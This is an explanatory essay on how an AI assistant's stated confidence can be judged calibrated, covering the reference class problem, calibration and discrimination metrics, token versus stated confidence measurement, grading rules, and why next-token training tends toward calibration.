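# What an AI Assistant's Stated Confidence Should Be Calibrated Against

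## Calibration and the question of which cases to count

A source of claims is calibrated if, of the claims it makes with confidence p, a share p turn out to be right. Meteorologists have long judged rain forecasts this way. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers now apply the same check to the large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can attach a percentage or a phrase like "fairly sure" to almost any answer. The check requires a set of cases to count over, which statisticians and philosophers call the reference class. Because an assistant answers questions on any subject from anyone, there are many possible reference classes, and the same stated confidence can be calibrated on one but not on another.

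Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether two drugs interact, and the assistant replies that it is 80% sure they do not. The two drugs either interact or they don't, so the outcome of this one case cannot show that 80% was the right figure. The figure has to be 80% of something. What that could be depends partly on how developers build an assistant. They first train a base model, a language model that learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. Post-training, the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, follows. There are then at least five candidates for what the nurse's 80% should match:

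- In the text that the base model learned from, 80% of the passages that lead up to such a question go on to deny an interaction.
- If the nurse put the same question to the assistant a hundred times, about 80 of the replies would deny an interaction.
- On a fixed set of test questions, 80% of the answers that the assistant gives with 80% confidence are correct.
- Of the answers that the assistant gives with 80% confidence to questions like this one, from nurses like this one, 80% are correct.
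- Nurses who hear "80% sure" come to rely on the answer about as much as an answer with an 80% chance of being right deserves.

How often a model gives the same answer to a question may not match how often it is right about similar questions. A model could say that two drugs don't interact in 80 out of 100 replies and still be wrong about most drug pairs of that kind.

### Four measures on ten answers

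Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks ten of the assistant's answers about drug pairs. The assistant stated 90% confidence in five of them, and four of those were right. It stated 50% confidence in the other five, and two of those were right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here the 90% bin has an accuracy of 80% and the 50% bin an accuracy of 40%. Both gaps are 0.10 and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

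The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, and every answer at 50% adds 0.25. The ten terms sum to 2.10, which gives a score of 0.21.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

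Calibration and discrimination can change independently. If the assistant had lowered both figures by ten points, to 80% and 40%, its ECE would have fallen to 0, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers would not have changed.

A second assistant gives the same ten answers and states 60% confidence in each. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated.

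| | Gives 90% or 50% | Always gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The second assistant has the better ECE, but its confidence doesn't help the nurse decide which answers to check. It gives the same 60% for the six right answers and the four wrong ones, so the nurse learns nothing about any single answer beyond the assistant's overall record. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always gives 0.7, and adds that anyone can push ECE towards zero by always reporting the overall accuracy on the dataset. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true frequencies. It is the sum of two parts, one for miscalibration and one for how mixed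 the outcomes are among answers with the same confidence. These parts are 0.01 and 0.20 for the first assistant, and 0 and 0.24 for the second. The first assistant does better overall because it loses 0.01 on calibration but gains 0.04 by better separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a real case very close to the constant 60%. Mariya tested two small open models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions from medical exams, using the probability each model gave to the letter of its chosen option as its confidence. One model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, was badly overconfident until Mariya applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's option scores by one fitted number and so softens or sharpens its probabilities without changing its answers. Scaling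 reduced the model's ECE to 0.042 in both languages, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was only 0.60 in English and 0.58 in Arabic. After scaling, its confidence was near 0.3 on 98% of the Arabic questions and 77% of the English ones, only a little above the accuracy expected from guessing. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.73 in English. Answering only the fifth of the English questions on which it was most confident would have cut its error rate from 44% to 10%.

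A constant prediction can be calibrated, but *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains how calibration is still useful. It defines predictions as calibrated on a set of events when they add up to the number of events in the set that occur. That count doesn't identify which events occur, but it is enough for someone who faces many decisions with the same stakes. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 3. Carrying the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level they use, a person who follows this rule will do at least as well over all the days as they would with any other cut-off. A nurse could set a cut-off for phoning the pharmacist in the same way. But if an assistant always gives 60%, any cut-off will have the nurse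 phone either every time or never.

Höltgen's result requires predictions to be calibrated on sets of events that the decision-maker cares about equally. This condition matters in medicine. An assistant may be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence across harmless and deadly drug interactions combined, but its accuracy on the deadly ones may still be far from 80%.

### One man, three probabilities

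John Venn wrote about the difficulty of choosing a set in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the problem of the reference class. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ, so the probability assigned to the case depends on which class is chosen.

The standard illustration is a rodeo that Cohen (1977) imagined in *The Probable and the Provable*, with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom 499 had paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The probability that any given spectator climbed over the fence is then 0.501, and Cohen asked whether the organisers could win a civil suit against one of them on that figure alone. His version has a single reference class, everyone in the seats. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, quote a variant with several classes from Bolinger (2020), *The rational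 impermissibility of accepting racial generalizations*. In this variant, Alfred, a Canadian and former boy scout, is at the rodeo. The probability of not having paid is 0.99 among all those attending, 0.1 among the former boy scouts, and 0.33 among the Canadians.

Judged as a spectator, Alfred almost certainly did not pay. Judged as a former boy scout he very probably did, and judged as a Canadian he probably did. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data, but that does not settle which class to use here. Former boy scouts and Canadians overlap, but neither class contains the other. The narrower class of Canadian former boy scouts has only one member at the rodeo, Alfred himself, and whether he paid is what we are trying to work out.

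Calibration cannot break the tie. An usher who gives 0.99 for every spectator is calibrated over the spectators, a scoutmaster who gives 0.1 for every former scout is calibrated over the former scouts, and someone who gives 0.33 for every Canadian is calibrated over the Canadians. All three have a flawless record on their own class, and they disagree about Alfred by up to 89 percentage points. (Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem eases when one model makes predictions about many people at once, though they grant that it remains for a single prediction.)

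Like Alfred, the nurse's two drugs belong to several classes: drug pairs, perhaps pairs that include a blood thinner, and pairs asked about in a hastily typed question on a night shift. The assistant's accuracy may differ between these classes.

### Hájek's argument that nobody escapes

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that variants of the reference class problem arise in versions of all the main rivals to frequentism, the view that probability is frequency. Philosophers usually regard the problem as one for frequentism alone, and many consider it fatal.

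The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, and somebody has to decide which cases to list. The logical interpretation defines probability as the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion, and "Alfred attended" and "Alfred is a former boy scout who attended" are different bodies of evidence. Propensity theories take probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and there are many ways to describe the set-up at the fence. Subjectivists take probability to be a person's degree of belief. Those who also require beliefs to follow known frequencies must explain which frequency Alfred's accuser should follow.

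Some versions of subjectivism avoid the reference class problem by accepting any internally consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they say so little that it becomes obscure why anyone should let probabilities guide inference or action. This is the crux of his paper, and a committed subjectivist would object that a theory of probability doesn't have to provide such guidance. That reply has little appeal for an assistant's stated confidence. A nurse asks how sure the assistant is because she wants something to act on, and internal consistency alone would let the assistant give any figure at all for these two drugs.

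Hájek then separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability that Alfred did not pay really is. The epistemological problem is which of the available probabilities a person should use in forming beliefs and making decisions. He claims to dissolve the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On his view, probability is a relation between a proposition and a condition, so "the probability that Alfred did not pay" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris". The probability is 0.99 given that he attended and 0.1 given that he was a boy scout, and the two do not conflict. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The organisers can know all three conditional probabilities and still have no rule for deciding whether to sue.

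Höltgen objects that naming the condition does not settle the probability either. Hájek's own example is the probability that John Smith lives to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Two mortality tables can give different ratios for such men, so the method of prediction matters as well as the class. Höltgen says the reference class problem is no real problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets and one chooses a method expected to be calibrated on the sets one cares about. This is good advice for a hospital that can compare tools on its own records. But the hospital must still decide which sets to care about, which is a form of the choice Hájek called epistemological. Höltgen is cautious about a person who faces only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because calibration is too much to expect on so small a set.

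Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated on every class at once, so demanding this of an assistant doesn't avoid the choice between classes. Hu (2024) makes this argument in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, which concerns the fairness of risk scores, such as estimates that a defendant will commit another crime. A score is commonly said to "mean the same" for members of two groups if it is calibrated within both, but Hu replies that people belong to many groups. For any predictor that makes mistakes, the cases it gets wrong form a group within which its scores are off. Among the assistant's wrong answers about drug pairs, for example, those it gave with "80% sure" are right 0% of the time. Nobody could have named that group in advance, so the proof leaves room for calibration within a list of groups specified beforehand. But because the assistant can't be calibrated on every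 class, the nurse can't ignore the question of which classes to use.

### A model together with a set of cases

The definition of calibration can now be complete. Let D be a distribution of cases: a population of questions, together with how often each kind comes up. A model is calibrated on D if, for every confidence level p,

P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is p) = p,

where the probability is over cases drawn from D. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that this standard definition already contains a choice of reference class, namely all the cases that received the same prediction, and that it inherits the problem Hájek described. Without D the left-hand side has no value. "This model is calibrated" is therefore an unfinished sentence, for the same reason that "the probability that Alfred did not pay" is.

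Whether an assistant appears calibrated can depend on the mix of cases it is tested on. Suppose it states 80% confidence in its answers about both common and rare drug pairs, but is right on 90% of the common pairs and 50% of the rare ones. On a test with 300 common pairs and 100 rare ones, it would get 270 + 50 = 320 out of 400 right, which is exactly 80%. Staff in an intensive care unit, where patients take unusual combinations, might ask about 100 common pairs and 300 rare ones. There the assistant would get 90 + 150 = 240 out of 400 right, or 60%. The pharmacist who ran the test could correctly report that the assistant is well calibrated, even though the nurse who works on the unit could correctly report that it is overconfident.

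This problem has already occurred in medicine, with prediction models far simpler than any assistant. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its calibration got steadily worse. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died; at the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients, procedures and care had changed in the meantime. Its discrimination, or ability to rank patients by risk, showed no systematic decline, with values between 0.79 and 0.85 on a measure equivalent to AUROC, even though its average prediction at the end was nearly three times the actual death rate. Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration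 typically holds up less well than discrimination across places and years. Discrimination also depends on the cases, and *Prediction tools for the personalized management of soft-tissue sarcomas of the extremity*, a review of cancer models, states that neither is an intrinsic property of a model.

Language models behave the same way. In Mariya's tests, before any scaling, the Qwen model gave more than 99% confidence to its answers on over half the questions in each language. Of those answers, 66% were right in English and 52% in Arabic. The two exams differ in subject, level and number of options, so the drop can't be attributed to Arabic, but it does show that confidence above 99% corresponded to different accuracy on the two sets of questions. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make quick decisions such as setting the priority of a support ticket, found a calibration error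 above the level expected from chance for almost every pairing of model and question. The direction of the error also changed from question to question for the same model, so a single correction, such as always subtracting ten points, would not work.

Pooling can hide such errors completely. If an assistant gives equal numbers of 90% and 50% answers, and both kinds are right 70% of the time, its average confidence equals its average accuracy, and a check with a single bin reports no error. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports a milder case. The model's calibration error was 0.035 when measured source by source, more than twice the pooled figure, because pooling let overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others. The errors depended more on the task than on the language, so a hospital that moved such a model to a new task would have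 to check its calibration again. The regions that an overall figure hides can also be large. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) examined 12 base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held on average 41% of the test cases.

More data from the same source does not help with any of this. Höltgen derives a bound on how far a random sample can differ from its population: if a model's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over some population of cases, at most 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would show an excess below 0.05. The bound applies only to samples drawn from that population. Testing a model on five thousand exam questions can measure its calibration on exam questions very precisely without showing how well calibrated it is on a hospital ward.

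A complete calibration claim about the nurse's assistant would state the model, the kind of confidence (its words or its internal probabilities), the questions, who asked them and when, and the share of right answers at each confidence level. Developers seldom publish even incomplete calibration claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

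## How token confidence and stated confidence are measured

To check an assistant's calibration, a researcher needs a confidence score for every answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The score can be token confidence, which comes from the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, or stated confidence, which comes from what the assistant writes about its own certainty. Researchers can measure each in several ways, which give different numbers for the same answer.

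### Four procedures on one question

Suppose the nurse asks which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin, a common blood thinner, and the assistant correctly replies "Vitamin K".

The most direct procedure uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. If the model gave "Vitamin" a probability of 0.60 and then "K" a probability of 0.90, the product, 0.54, is the probability that it would begin its reply with these two tokens if it sampled each one from its own probabilities. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.90 each have a product of only 0.35. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. For "Vitamin K", this length-normalised score is √0.54,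 or about 0.73. Some use only the first token's probability, which is 0.60, and *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the ordinary average, which would be 0.75.

None of these figures is the probability that vitamin K reverses warfarin. The product is the probability of one exact string, and the model could also have written "Vit K" or "phytonadione", the drug name for vitamin K1. The correct versions split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They found good calibration when the model chose from lettered options by answering with a letter, and would not have expected it in other formats. A false sentence can also have very probable tokens. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs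 Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits the words around it.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the problem of competing wordings with a second procedure, P(True). The model first answers the question. A new prompt then repeats the question, shows "Vitamin K" as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next token. "Vitamin K" and "phytonadione" no longer compete, because the model can give both a high probability of being true.

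The researchers tested this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on programs and worked mathematics.

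A third procedure, answer agreement, doesn't use token probabilities at all. The researcher asks the model the same question M times, with random sampling switched on, and computes

agreement = (number of the M replies that match the original answer) / M.

If seven of ten replies name vitamin K in some form, agreement is 0.7. A person or a program has to decide which replies match. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared numbers or exact strings for mathematics problems. For other questions, they used a small language model, which counted two answers as the same if each implied the other. Taking more samples makes the estimate of agreement more precise. If the model would repeat its answer 80% of the time in the long run, the standard error is 0.13 with ten samples and 0.04 with a hundred.

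Agreement estimates how likely the model is to repeat an answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be correct. For example, a model asked to name any drug that interacts with warfarin could name a different one each time, and its agreement would be near 0 even if every answer were correct.

The last procedure is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the language model GPT-3 to follow an arithmetic answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%". They compared these statements with the token probability of the answer and with a score much like P(True). The assistant presents the figure as the probability that its answer is right, which is what the nurse wants to know. But the figure is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often such answers are right. Xiong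 and colleagues found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

If the assistant replies in words, such as "very likely", a researcher must first convert the words to numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two conversions in *Just Ask for Calibration*. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase meant to them, and the other used the model's accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on science questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey's numbers and 0.064 with the accuracy-based numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studies a third possible source, the models themselves,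 by asking them to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain".

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid of token and stated confidence. The model begins a stated confidence with "0.", and the method reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If "8" has a probability of 0.7 and "9" has 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.88, where 0.85 and 0.95 are the midpoints of the ranges 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. The score comes from the probabilities of the tokens that state the confidence, not of the tokens in the answer.

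With invented but plausible figures, the nurse's one answer could have these four scores:

| Procedure | Score | What it needs | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens (product) | 0.54 | Access to token probabilities | The model writing this exact string after this exact text |
| P(True) | 0.85 | Access to token probabilities and a second prompt | The model choosing "True" when shown the answer |
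| Answer agreement | 0.70 | Many samples and a way to match answers by meaning | The model giving an answer with this meaning if asked again |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | One reply, and a conversion table if it is in words | The answer being right, according to the assistant |

### The same answer after different text

Token confidence depends on the text before the answer as well as on the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this affects comparisons between token confidence and stated confidence. They tested five open chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on four sets of questions: trivia, school science, common misconceptions and a selection of exam subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 answers.

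Kim and Kang used a single prompt to ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, so each answer and its stated confidence came from the same reply. They then held the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, fed the answer back to the model after different text, and took the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In one condition the answer followed the bare question, and in another it followed the original prompt.

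The average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Averaged over the 20 settings, the two signals scored as follows:

| | Stated confidence | Token confidence, bare question | Token confidence, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The two ECE figures for token confidence are almost equal, but they come from opposite errors. Token confidence was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 settings, and too high after the original prompt in all 20. Which text gave better calibration therefore depended on how often the model was right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where it was below 50%.

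Kim and Kang focused on the gap between the two signals, defined as the ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of token confidence, or the same difference in AUROC. With the bare question, the average size of the gap was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Changing the text moved the gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. Under each measure, the better signal switched in eight settings, counting only switches that were clear of statistical noise.

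The text has this effect because a model's probabilities cover the form of a reply as well as its content. The probability of the bare reply "Vitamin K" is roughly

P(the reply is just a name) × P("Vitamin K", given that the reply is just a name).

When a question comes without instructions about format, a chat assistant often answers in a full sentence, such as "Warfarin's effect is reversed by vitamin K". If it gives just a name in 20% of replies, and 75% of those names are "Vitamin K", the reply "Vitamin K" has a probability of 0.15. An instruction to give only a short guess might raise the 20% to 96%, which would raise the reply's probability to 0.72 without making the model any more confident that the answer is vitamin K. The instruction can also change how answers to different questions rank by probability, because some questions invite a full sentence more than others do.

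Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. When they added an instruction to give only a short guess, without asking for any confidence, the average token score rose from 0.185 to 0.562 and its AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.033, depending on the label before the answer. When the models chose from lettered options, which leaves little room for replies to vary in form, the ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it still changed by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other.

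A second reason is that the models chose the most probable token at each step under the original prompt, which gave their answers an advantage when scored after that prompt. Kim and Kang checked this by collecting a second answer to each question under a different prompt. The two answers had nearly the same average score after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answer generated under it scored 0.187 higher.

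The headline figures depend on using the bare question as the baseline, which is an extreme choice. Between the short-guess instruction and the full original prompt, the gap changed by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no reversal in which signal was better could be distinguished from noise. Researchers who use two similar short-answer prompts therefore run a much smaller risk. The effect was at least as large in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as in the small ones. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

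A hospital that used token confidence to decide which answers to send to the pharmacist would have to set its cut-off with the prompt it uses in practice. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that turned token scores into calibrated probabilities when the answers followed one text, then applied it to the same answers when they followed another. With their more flexible method, the Brier score was 0.17 to 0.20 when they fitted and tested the correction on the same text, and on average 0.12 to 0.15 higher when they tested it on the other text.

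Stated confidence has its own sensitivities. Kim and Kang put ready-made answers in the place of the model's guess and let it write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main spelling than in the first listed alternative, though both were correct. Across all four sets of questions, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. (The models were also somewhat more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's.)

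### Why earlier studies disagreed

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that for assistants such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Xiong and colleagues soon found that stated confidence did worse than agreement between samples, and Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that it did worse than token probabilities. The three studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily disagree about whether token or stated confidence is better.

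Many of the companies whose assistants Tian and colleagues tested did not give access to token probabilities. The researchers therefore drew ten answers to each question, had a GPT model decide which were equivalent, and compared stated confidence with the frequency of the most common answer. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for answer frequency.

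Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5, which reasoned step by step before each answer. Averaged over five datasets, agreement had an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730, while stated confidence had 0.250 and 0.564. The biggest difference was on school arithmetic, where the AUROC was 0.927 for agreement and 0.548 for stated confidence. According to the researchers, this is because correct samples tend to match each other, while incorrect ones tend to differ.

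Another result from Xiong and colleagues resolves much of the conflict with Tian and colleagues, who had got some of their best figures by asking for several guesses with a probability for each. When Xiong and colleagues used that technique, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than agreement, but an AUROC of 0.652, clearly worse. With a good prompt, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as agreement but worse at picking out wrong answers. Tian and colleagues emphasised calibration, while Xiong and colleagues emphasised picking out wrong answers.

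Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* Their prompt told the model to add "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer, and they measured token probabilities under the same prompt. This setup resembles the condition that favoured token confidence in Kim and Kang's experiment. For the Llama 2 chat model, token confidence matched the correctness of the answer in 73% of cases, and stated confidence matched it in 45%.

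This comparison was uneven because only token confidence was adjusted to the dataset. It needs a cut-off to become a yes-or-no verdict, and Ni and colleagues chose the best one using a fifth of the dataset's questions. Llama 2 was right on only 30% of the questions, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have matched in 70% of cases, nearly as many as token confidence did. For ChatGPT, token confidence beat that rule by more, matching in 67% of cases, compared with 58% for the rule and 53% for stated confidence.

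Such differences are easy to miss because papers often leave out details. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods in total. The papers fully described the prompt used to obtain the probability-based score for only eleven of those methods. Six of the eleven prompts did not ask for confidence, and five did.

Newer results also don't show that either token or stated confidence is better calibrated in general. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two on multiple-choice exam questions in English and several African languages. They were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, stated confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token confidence, and it remained worse on questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

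Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on mathematics and factual questions. This raises another choice for token confidence, between averaging over the whole response and averaging over the final answer only. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
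| Token confidence, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Stated confidence scores between the two versions of token confidence, so a researcher could make either signal look better by choosing which tokens to count. Zollo and colleagues got this result even though they had picked the best of ten prompts for stated confidence. Agreement did far better on both measures, as it had on AUROC for Xiong and colleagues, but it requires a hundred extra responses per question.

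### Deciding which answers are right

Calibration also depends on the rule used to mark answers right or wrong. If the answer key is "vitamin K", an exact-match rule marks "phytonadione" wrong, and a rule that only checks whether the reply contains the key marks "certainly not vitamin K" right. Other common methods score the word overlap between the reply and the key, or use another language model to judge.

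When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient grading rule with exact matching, accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on the three datasets where they could compare the two. The ECE gap between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were above accuracy under the lenient rule, so the stricter rule made both look worse by about the same amount. With the bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy, so the stricter rule moved accuracy closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence.

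A bad correctness rule can also favour particular confidence scores. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight scores under seven correctness rules and found that changing only the rule changed their ranking. One cause was answer length. The product of token probabilities is lower for long answers, and some word-overlap rules tend to mark long answers wrong, so part of the product's apparent ability to detect errors comes from length. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, did well under such rules but came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed best with the researchers' hand labels on 450 answers.

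Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show why such systematic errors are worse than random ones. If a rule flips each verdict at random with probability q, the measured AUROC is on average

true AUROC × (1 − 2q) + q.

With q = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every score moves towards 0.5, but their order stays the same. Errors that depend on the answer can change the order, so a researcher can pick a rule that favours a particular method. One score, the probability of the answer's least probable token, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of tests under the reference rule and in 50% under the rules that suited it best. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judge models and prompts, and found that using four judges roughly halved the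 variability.

Language-model judges can still make mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies both the confidence and the verdicts, its errors may coincide and make the confidence look better than it is. In a small check against one person's judgements, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found several automatic grading rules adequate for short answers but much less reliable for long ones.

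The formula for calibration error matters far less than any of this. Kim and Kang replaced the usual ten-bin ECE with three alternatives that don't use fixed bins, and the gap between the two signals changed by an average of 0.027 or less. The number of settings in which the better signal switched stayed at eight with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins.

### What a calibration report must state

Kim and Kang end with a checklist for comparisons of token and stated confidence. Extended to cover answer agreement as well, it would require a report on the nurse's assistant to give:

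- the prompt that produced the answers, and whether the model wrote the most probable token each time or sampled at random;
- for token confidence, the full text before the answer, including the hidden formatting of the chat, together with the tokens counted and how the researcher combined them;
- for stated confidence, the exact request and scale, and any table that converts phrases to numbers;
- for answer agreement, the number of samples, the sampling settings and the rule for matching answers;
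- confirmation that the confidence score and the correctness label belong to the same answer, since some researchers could mistakenly score the answer key instead of what the model wrote;
- the correctness rule, and whether the assistant chose from options or wrote freely;
- both a calibration error, with its bins, and a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, with intervals that show the statistical uncertainty.

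Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users and any software that acts on the assistant's replies usually see only the text, which matters when choosing which signal to report. They can learn little about the "80% sure" on the screen from a figure for token confidence. If the hospital's own software reads token probabilities to decide which answers go to the pharmacist, that figure is the relevant one, and the hospital should measure it again whenever someone edits the prompt.

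## Calibration to the text a base model was trained on

The nurse's "80% sure" could match the share of relevant passages in the base model's training text that state that there is no interaction. Ordinary training brings a base model close to this kind of calibration without any separate training for it. Under some conditions, a model that meets this standard is also calibrated to the truth.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

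Developers train a base model by reducing its log loss. The loss at each position in a training text is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next.

Suppose 100 training passages are identical up to some point, after which 70 continue with "yes" and 30 with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q and "no" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

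The average log loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, the share of passages that say "yes", because log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

Real training is less tidy. Most long passages occur only once, and no model reaches the lowest possible loss. But calibration needs much less than a perfect model, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show with a short argument. Take all the pieces of text to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Say the model gives this set a total probability of c, while a share a of real text falls in it. Now multiply the probability of everything in the set by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

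ln(1 − c + cs) − a ln s.

At s = 1, before any change, the slope of this expression is c − a. If c is 0.6 and a is 0.7, the slope is −0.1, so increasing s slightly would lower the loss. Whenever c and a differ, a small change in s would lower the loss. Training consists of many such small improvements, so it should close the gap in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

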